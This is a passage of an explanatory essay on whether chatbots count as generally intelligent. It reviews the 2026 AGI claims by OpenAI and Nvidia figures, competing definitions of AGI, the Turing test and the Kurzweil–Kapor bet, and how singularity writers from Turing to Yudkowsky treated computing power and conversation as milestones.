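# Are chatbots generally intelligent? Computing power and fluent conversation as signs of AI progress

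## What people disagree about when they ask whether chatbots are generally intelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do many kinds of task, including new ones, at roughly human level. Researchers have never agreed on how to define it or test for it. For decades, writers forecasting its arrival watched for two signs: computers with as much processing power as the brain, and machines that talk well enough to pass for human. Both signs have arguably appeared, but people who know the technology well still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

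The dispute is about chatbots, programs that converse with people. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next word well. They then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. This training makes the chatbot fluent, meaning that it can produce language that sounds human and suits the conversation. A fluent answer is not necessarily true or well reasoned.

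### The claims of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, without saying which definition he meant. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said people at OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

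Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained Astra (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Nvidia had supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of companies' claims about LLMs, responded within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did,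 but his claim could still be true. The missing definition is the more serious complaint, because without one nobody can check the claim.

The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, supported Marcus on that point. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both statements and found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Huang had been more specific in March, when he declared on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved, in the sense of an AI able to create a billion-dollar company. No AI is known to have built such a company, and Roytburg observed that the September post did not include this criterion.

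OpenAI once had a contractual reason to care what AGI meant, because an agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was now formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the contractual trigger was gone and that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack and interprets it to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

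### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and security. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, adopted it as the name of a research programme. Most of their colleagues were then building programs for single jobs, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Goertzel recalls in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase".

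These researchers wanted generality. They expected machines to overtake people some day, and they had a separate name for that, artificial superintelligence. They gave no special importance to matching a human, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point."

OpenAI's charter defines AGI quite differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hanna and Bender, 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). Unlike the older sense, this definition requires that the systems work largely on their own, that they outperform people, and that the work be the kind somebody pays for. A program that could make a mediocre attempt at almost any request, with a person checking each step, might be an AGI in the older sense but would fall far short of the charter's definition. Conversely, a collection of specialised systems that together outperformed people at most jobs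 might meet the charter's definition even if none of them was general on its own.

That last possibility has already come up. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting one system with what several have done.

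OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both definitions in Information Age. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society rewards, and that it leaves out care and ethical judgement. She also asked which humans OpenAI meant by "smarter than humans", at what tasks, and with what tools. Her objection to "economically valuable" seems the weaker of the two, since a definition may focus on paid work simply because it is easy to observe and its automation matters to many people. Her questions about "smarter" are harder to answer, because there is nothing to measure until someone specifies the humans, tasks and tools.

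### Breadth and level

Much of the confusion comes from conflating how many kinds of thing a system can do with how well it does them. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and the first LLMs, which were barely articulate but could be asked about nearly anything. Someone who cares chiefly about breadth can date AGI to several years ago, while someone who also requires a high level of ability across that breadth may still be waiting for it.

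A widely cited definition, which Roytburg quotes, tries to fix both. It counts a system as AGI once its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" equal or exceed those of an adult with a good education. Marcus helped to develop it. The main proposals differ on both counts:

| Definition | Range of tasks | Standard of performance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, and highly autonomous |
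| OpenAI's looser formula | Unstated | "Smarter than humans" |
| Goertzel and the early AGI researchers | Open-ended | No fixed level |
| The "well-educated adult" definition | Everything such an adult can think through | Equal to that adult, or better |
| Huang in March 2026 | One undertaking, a billion-dollar company | Beyond nearly all humans |

Even when a definition settles both, people can still disagree about how much gaps in ability matter. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but it would be weak evidence against the claim that Astra is competent across most of them, and people have blind spots too.

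At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who had left OpenAI that year, listed ten very different tasks. They allowed for some gaps by proposing to treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. In his first comments on Astra, reproduced in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten. Forrester replies that several of them describe superintelligence. This seems fair for the screenplay at least, since hardly any well-educated adults could write one that good.

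Some researchers would judge a system by how much text and computing power it needs to perform well, which is separate from the breadth and level of its abilities. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet before it can reason. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn better. By that standard, Bach could accept all of Astra's test scores and still not call it "general".

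### The Turing test and the worth of a signal

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a way around such disagreements. Since nobody could say what intelligence was, he replaced the question with a contest whose result could be observed. In the standard Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine. Each tries to pass as the human, and the judge must then decide which one is. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine. At 50% the judges are doing no better than chance, and above 50% they find the machine more convincing than the real person. Some experimenters use a shorter version in which the judge talks to only one party and decides whether it is human. This version is easier for the machine to pass because the judge has no human to compare it with.

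On Stratechery, Brockman recalled how much Turing's paper had impressed him as a young programmer. His interviewer remarked that AI had "obviously" become able to talk like a human long ago, and the two moved straight on to whether AGI requires continual learning. Neither treated human-like conversation as settling whether machines are generally intelligent. Asking how much passing Turing's test should change one's estimate of how close machines are to general intelligence helps explain how the test could go from a definition of success to a brief mention.

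How strongly passing a test supports the claim that a system is generally intelligent depends on how likely a generally intelligent system would be to pass and how likely a system without general intelligence would be to pass. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the system was generally intelligent, as estimated before the test, by this ratio gives the new odds.

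Two people can read the same transcript of a chatbot passing a conversation test, calculate correctly, and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they disagree about how often a non-general system would pass. Suppose both start out 20% confident that the chatbot is generally intelligent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and both think a general system would pass 90% of the time. The first reader thinks a non-general system would pass 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, and the pass moves the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The second thinks a non-general system would pass only 1% of the time, so the ratio is 90, and the odds become 90 to 4, a probability of about 96%.

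By contrast, with the same starting point, failing the test lowers the estimate to about 3% if non-general systems pass 30% of the time, and to about 2% if they pass 1% of the time. So while machines kept failing, people with very different ideas about what conversation requires could all accept the test and draw the same conclusion from it, and their disagreement began to matter only when machines started to pass.

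Much of the present dispute is over how often a system without general intelligence would pass a conversation test. One can argue that this would be very rare because a conversation may turn to any subject, so no narrow trick would be enough. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds a similar view. He tells Musser that predicting the next word well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. One can also argue that it would happen more often, because LLMs have absorbed so much human writing that they can sound like a thinking person without doing much of the thinking. The rate also depends on the test, since five minutes of small talk with a casual judge would rule out far fewer of these systems than an hour with an expert who is looking for mistakes.

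The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark score, or to the news that a computer has matched the brain's processing power. People can't use it to reach an answer until they mean the same thing by "generally intelligent". A reader using Goertzel's old sense of the term and one using the definition in OpenAI's charter are estimating the probabilities of different events.

### How opinion divides

Most positions in the debate belong to one of four families, though some people borrow from more than one.

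Some people think AGI is already here. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that it was, because the LLMs of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

Others reply that fluency is not understanding, and that high benchmark scores are a poor guide to real-world flexibility. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue this in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

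A third group thinks generality comes in degrees and should be measured rather than declared present or absent. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, for example, grades breadth and performance separately.

The remaining critics think the question is not useful. Hanna and Bender consider "AGI" a vague label that serves the financial interests of the people who use it, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against letting it set the field's direction. Johnson comes close to this position. She denies that Astra is AGI because she finds no definition stable enough to judge it by.

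Surveys give only a rough idea of how many researchers hold each view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, gathered 475 responses, most of them from academics, for its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. Of the respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Anyone who thought the chatbots of the day already qualified is unlikely to have given that answer, so the "already here" camp can have been at most about a quarter of the sample. In addition, 77% gave designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly. But the survey took place well over a year before Astra, and much of what the respondents were judging is now obsolete.

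Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, helped conduct a newer survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers. Most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth, according to Roytburg. That effect would be large by historical standards but very small compared with the growth of 5%, 10% or more that the heads of AI companies talk about. These forecasts are weak evidence about AGI, though, because a person could think Astra is generally intelligent and still expect firms to take years to work out how to use it.

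## How writers on the singularity used computing power and conversation as milestones

Writers on the technological singularity did much to popularize brain-level computing power and human-like conversation as milestones in AI. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Some of these writers thought machines would need as much computing power as a brain before they could think, and some used the growth of computing power to predict when that would happen. A few took human-like conversation as proof that a machine had reached human level. But several thought a different milestone mattered most, a machine that could design better machines.

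### Turing's forecast and Turing's criterion

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) combined computing power and conversation in one forecast. Turing expected that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play his "imitation game" well. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the computer from the human. That much storage is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer at the time.

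The 70% figure is part of Turing's forecast of how far programmers would get by about 2000, not a pass mark for thinking. His criterion comes earlier in the paper and has no percentage or time limit. He first described a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman, a real woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator must work out which is which. He then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. This question was to replace "Can machines think?" If the man fooled the interrogator in 40% of games and the machine did so in 30%, the forecast would have come true, but the machine would have failed the criterion.

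Turing also had in mind more searching conversations than an average interrogator could hold in five minutes. In his sample dialogue, an examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet why "a summer's day" could not be a winter's day, then presses it on the answer. He compared this to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He thought passing would be enough to set aside doubts about machine thought but was not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from us that it played the game badly. He called the original question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and predicted that by the end of the century educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to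 the paper, said Turing meant it less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take the idea seriously.

Turing treated adequate hardware as a precondition for a machine to play the imitation game, and he thought engineers had nearly met it. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, and supposed that most of it held visual impressions. He allowed 10⁹ digits for the game, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He saw no need for faster machines, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. "The problem is mainly one of programming," he wrote. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could fill the store in fifty years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion). He thought it better to write a simple program resembling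 a child's mind and then educate it. On this view, having a large enough computer is little help in predicting when a machine will be able to hold a conversation.

### Good's machine that designs machines

The statistician I. J. Good was more interested in what a machine could build than in whether it could match a person. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In his earlier *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), he had suggested that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior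 to our superior once it could do its own programming.

Human-level intelligence has no special importance in this argument, and machines might not stay at that level for long. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to stop at human-level intelligence, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He did not show how he arrived at double, but the argument depends only on the extra cost being modest.

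Good wanted his machine to handle ordinary language "with great facility" so that its instructor could teach it quickly and, later, so that it could teach the instructor. He also thought that natural language might be an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. He saw language as something the machine would need for its work, and did not propose conversation as a test of its progress. A chatbot that talks perfectly but cannot improve on its makers' designs would still lack the ability that starts Good's intelligence explosion.

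Good was less sure about hardware. Computers seemed likely to pulse a million times faster than the brain, but the brain does far more things at once. He therefore guessed that the machine would be "ultraparallel", probably with a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, though he allowed that a machine with reliable components might need far fewer operations than the brain performs. This description of the technology has held up well. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

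Like Turing, Good worried that a machine could succeed by repeating stored material without understanding it. A chess program might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, which Good called "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which would remove the benefit of memorised openings without changing the general principles of chess.

### Moravec's use of hardware as a clock

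Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave hardware a much larger role. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, he wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive (Moravec, 1998). *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* gives his evidence (Moravec, 1998). Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers were short of money and moved to cheaper machines, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. From 1990 it doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and over the same period programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. Moravec concluded that researchers had already had the ideas but had lacked computers powerful enough to make them work.

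Hans Moravec estimated, by scaling up from the retina, that matching a human brain would take about 100 million MIPS. He expected the largest supercomputers to reach that speed within a decade, but he did not expect this to produce human-level AI, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought the more important date was when that much computing power would cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

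Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his estimates had changed over the years:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second needed | Kind of machine | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about twenty years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
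| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold, and his date for human-level machines moved more than four decades later. Some of the delay was political, because he realised that no government would pay for a crash programme. His 1988 book *Mind Children* still expected human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010. By 1998 he expected human-level machines by 2040, a decade or more after the necessary hardware became cheap.

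Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought this was a giant mistake. In an exchange of comments on his paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998), he argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and takes trillions of operations per second and a great store of knowledge, so programs that imitated only conscious reasoning would never get far. The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers mattered. If progress depended on the machine on the typical researcher's desk, he said, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, and he asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

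In Moravec's history, computing power and results rose together, but this would also happen if better methods and more data were partly responsible. Researchers made little progress during the long period when computing power stayed at 1 MIPS, which supports his case but doesn't show that power was all they lacked.

Moravec expected human-level conversation to come at the end of AI's development. He compared human abilities to a landscape and improving computers to a flood. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands and were already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the high peaks. Once the water covered the peaks, machines would be able to interact "as intelligently as any human on any subject", and the presence of minds in them would be "self-evident". On this account, conversation proves human-level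 ability because a machine would already need to have mastered so many other skills. LLMs have learned to talk fluently while still having trouble with physical skills, so fluent conversation does not guarantee that a machine has the other abilities.

### Vinge's warning signs

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended heavily on hardware: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", and close links between people and machines. The fourth was biological enhancement of the human brain.

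He thought powerful hardware was probably necessary for human-equivalent intelligence but not enough to produce it. Until computers were as powerful as a brain, he thought, it was "probably foolish" to expect such intelligence. Because developing the software would involve false starts and experiments, thinking machines would probably have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. Estimates of the brain's power also varied widely. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants expected computers to match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

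Vinge then listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached:

- Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until truly productive work belonged to a shrinking elite and technological unemployment finally became real.
- Ideas would spread faster. Early in his career a radical idea had taken decades to enter the culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted he might simply be losing his imagination with age.
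- Science-fiction writers, who try to work out what technology will do, would find the future harder and harder to describe. He said this was already happening.

His list of symptoms does not include passing for human in conversation. He expected the symptoms to give little warning of the singularity, which might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". If there were to be no singularity, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

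Vinge's symptoms are weaker evidence than they look, because automation of skilled work and the rapid spread of ideas would follow from any very useful technology, including one that never exceeds human intelligence. Vinge recognized this: "The superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches". He also doubted that speed alone would be enough, since running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years would probably not produce any human insight. If he was right, a computer may have many times the brain's processing power and still be nowhere near superhuman intelligence.

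### Kurzweil's two dates and the bet with Kapor

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used conversation as a milestone for human-level machine intelligence and computing power as a milestone for the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, as judged by the Turing test, and that the singularity would follow in 2045. He based the later date on continued growth in computing, calculating that by then the machine intelligence created each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

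Kurzweil backed the first date with a bet against Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice. Turing had left open the length of the conversation and the skill of the judges, and Kurzweil (2002) specified both in *A wager on the Turing test*.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or name someone who does, and those two members choose a third to represent a middle position. The committee picks three human judges and three human "foils", people whom the judges do not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer try to seem as human as possible and may invent their life histories. Nobody taking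 part may have had their intelligence enhanced by machines or genetic engineering.

The computer must meet two conditions:

- **Human determination.** Each judge decides whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine. At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human.
- **Rank order.** Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

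If the three judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 2, its median rank is 2. It then meets the ranking condition if the foils' medians are 1, 2 and 4, even though no judge ranked it the most human of the four. This test is much harder than the one in Turing's forecast because the interviews last 24 times as long, the committee can choose skilled judges, and the computer must persuade most of them.

The test is also noisy because it has so few judges. If a computer were indistinguishable from a person, the judges would rank it at random, and it would meet the ranking condition in only somewhat more than half of trials. Each session must include at least three trials, but the general rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee will need to decide that before it can rule on the bet.

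Each man wrote an essay on why he would win. Kurzweil argued that by 2029 hardware would easily exceed the brain's capacity, and scientists would have reverse-engineered the brain and could copy its methods in software. The resulting machine, he said, could then educate itself by reading. Kapor replied that human intelligence depends on having a body, feeling emotions and living among other people. He argued that much of what people learn this way is never written down, so a good judge could expose a machine by asking about experiences that only humans have.

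Neither essay describes what happened next very well. LLMs learned to converse by predicting text, and nobody had to reverse-engineer the brain first. Kurzweil's remark about reading was more accurate than his theory of where the software would come from. Kapor's argument has held up less well, because people write at length about their bodies, griefs and embarrassments, and LLMs have been trained on a great deal of that writing. The rules also weaken his argument, because they let every candidate make up a past. The computer can therefore invent human experiences instead of having them, as long as it keeps them consistent through two hours of questioning. This tests memory and reasoning, but it isn't the test Kapor's argument calls for.

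The bet remains open, and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. Either man, or another committee member, can call for a session before then if he finds the money for it.

### What forecasters expect

Several forecasting sites use a Turing test as a marker of progress. On Metaculus, where users estimate the chances of future events, Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, asked about the bet directly. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a test in which the judges know what they are doing and try hard to unmask the machine. The easier "silver" test takes its name from the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition, and Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* asked about that one. A market on a rival site,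 Manifold's *AGI When?*, asks for the year in which a system capable of passing a high-quality adversarial test first exists. The latest figures available for each are:

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI win Kurzweil's bet for him before 2030? | 85% | October 2025 |
| When will an AI pass a long, informed, adversarial test? | Median May 2029; middle half of estimates from November 2026 to October 2033 | October 2025 |
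| Will an AI pass the "silver" test by 2026? | 60% when the question closed | By December 2024 |
| How long after the "silver" test will AGI arrive? | Median 1.33 years | October 2025 |
| When will a system able to pass a high-quality test exist? | 2046 | May 2026 |

The Metaculus figures predate all of the models released in 2026, so they show what forecasters thought before the events that prompted the present argument. They had been fairly stable. In February 2025 the median for the adversarial test was February 2029, only three months sooner than the later figure. Manifold's figure has been unstable, moving from an expected year of 2036 in March 2026 to 2046 in May. A change that large within two months is hard to read as a considered change of opinion, so the number deserves little weight.

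The forecasts on the two main Metaculus questions are hard to reconcile. The median of May 2029 for the adversarial test implies only slightly better than even odds that an AI will pass it before 2030, compared with 85% for the test in the bet. Yet both tests involve long conversations with judges who want to catch the machine. Different people answered the two questions, 525 for the bet and 175 for the adversarial test, and small differences in the rules may matter a good deal. At the least, "passing the Turing test" is too vague to forecast without specifying which test.

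The sites also differ on what passing a Turing test would mean. Manifold resolves its "AGI When?" market by a Turing test, as if passing the test and reaching AGI were the same event. The Metaculus question about the gap between the "silver" test and AGI treats them as separate events about a year apart. Only 41 people had answered it, but it shows that some forecasters regard conversation as an early sign of AGI rather than its arrival.

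### Arguments that need neither sign

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for a singularity in a form that depends on no particular milestone. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

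1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that such a simulation would be intelligent. The third premise is Good's argument that a more intelligent designer can design a more intelligent machine.

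Hardware plays a small part in Chalmers's argument. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck and that "hardware extrapolation is not a good guide". He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave better than even odds of seeing it before 2100. He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and so speed up their own work. If human-level machines double their speed after two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, with speed heading towards infinity until it reaches physical limits. On his definitions, greater speed alone does not make a machine more intelligent, so a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion.

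Chalmers shares Turing's interest in behaviour. Some philosophers argue that a machine could act intelligently and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining intelligence, for this argument, as how a system behaves and is disposed to behave. A machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. His definition covers everything the system can do and gives conversation no special weight. The argument as he first states it also assumes a scale on which to compare minds, and anyone who doubts that intelligence is a single measurable thing will object to that assumption.

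Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, similarly changed his mind about hardware. In a 1996 essay, he extrapolated from the growth of computing speed to a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the estimate. The Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky founded, came to suspect that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would need new insight and would not be solved by waiting for faster chips.

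In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as an agreed signal that AGI was close. He began with a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When they were with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it, only 10% reported it. People look to others to see whether there is an emergency, while trying to look calm themselves. A fire alarm adds little to what people can learn from the smoke, but it makes it socially acceptable to leave.

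Yudkowsky argued that AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm. Even the leading people in a field can misjudge how close it is to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they were flying. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a kind of language puzzle that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, and within months researchers made a large and unexpected advance on it.

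Yudkowsky claimed that even if there were good evidence, people would not agree on it, because some would find respectable reasons to wait. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor is about as close as anyone has come to a fire alarm, since two people who disagree promised in advance to accept the result of a specified test. But it binds only the two of them, and only on who won, so Kapor could lose and still deny that the computer thinks. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against the possibility that agreement comes gradually, with each new result persuading a few more people until hardly anyone disagrees, which the smoke experiment does not rule out.

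### The claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several prominent people said that the singularity had already started. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July, "We are now in the singularity," and Elon Musk made a similar claim the same month. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, said the world had entered it on January 1. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year.

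Chalmers, following Yudkowsky, distinguishes three meanings of "singularity". Writers in the tradition of Kurzweil mean that technological change keeps accelerating, those who follow Vinge mean a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events, and those who follow Good mean an intelligence explosion. Altman's statement mostly fits the first meaning, because he added that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point. But Kurzweil's own date is still nineteen years off, and a smooth exponential has no point at which the singularity begins unless someone picks one. Clark's date and the Collisons' could fit any of the three meanings.

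Altman has also borrowed from the other traditions. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the world was past the "event horizon", which is Vinge's idea. But he also predicted what AI would do in each of the next two years, which on Vinge's account should be difficult after that point. In the same essay, he described the use of AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". This is the closest he comes to Good's idea, and of the criteria he invokes, it is the one observers could most easily check. They could measure how much of the work of designing new models is done by existing models, and how much faster the work goes as a result.

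Good would probably have put that stage before the explosion. He expected that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines working very closely together, and that their successes would attract large grants for further development. The explosion required a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Vinge's singularity also required superhuman intelligence. So anyone who says the singularity has begun, in either man's sense, is claiming much more than that chatbots are generally intelligent.

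## The view that general intelligence has already arrived

The more modest claim, that chatbots are already generally intelligent, was in print years before the company announcements of September 2026. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they showed GPT-4 solving new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and said openly that it had a form of general intelligence. The word "sparks" left some room for doubt, but two later essays are much less tentative. One reaches its conclusion by comparing LLMs with people, and the other by comparing them with earlier AI.

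### The comparison with people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in the journal *Nature* in February, and answered yes. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin studies the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

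1. People have general intelligence. A pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.
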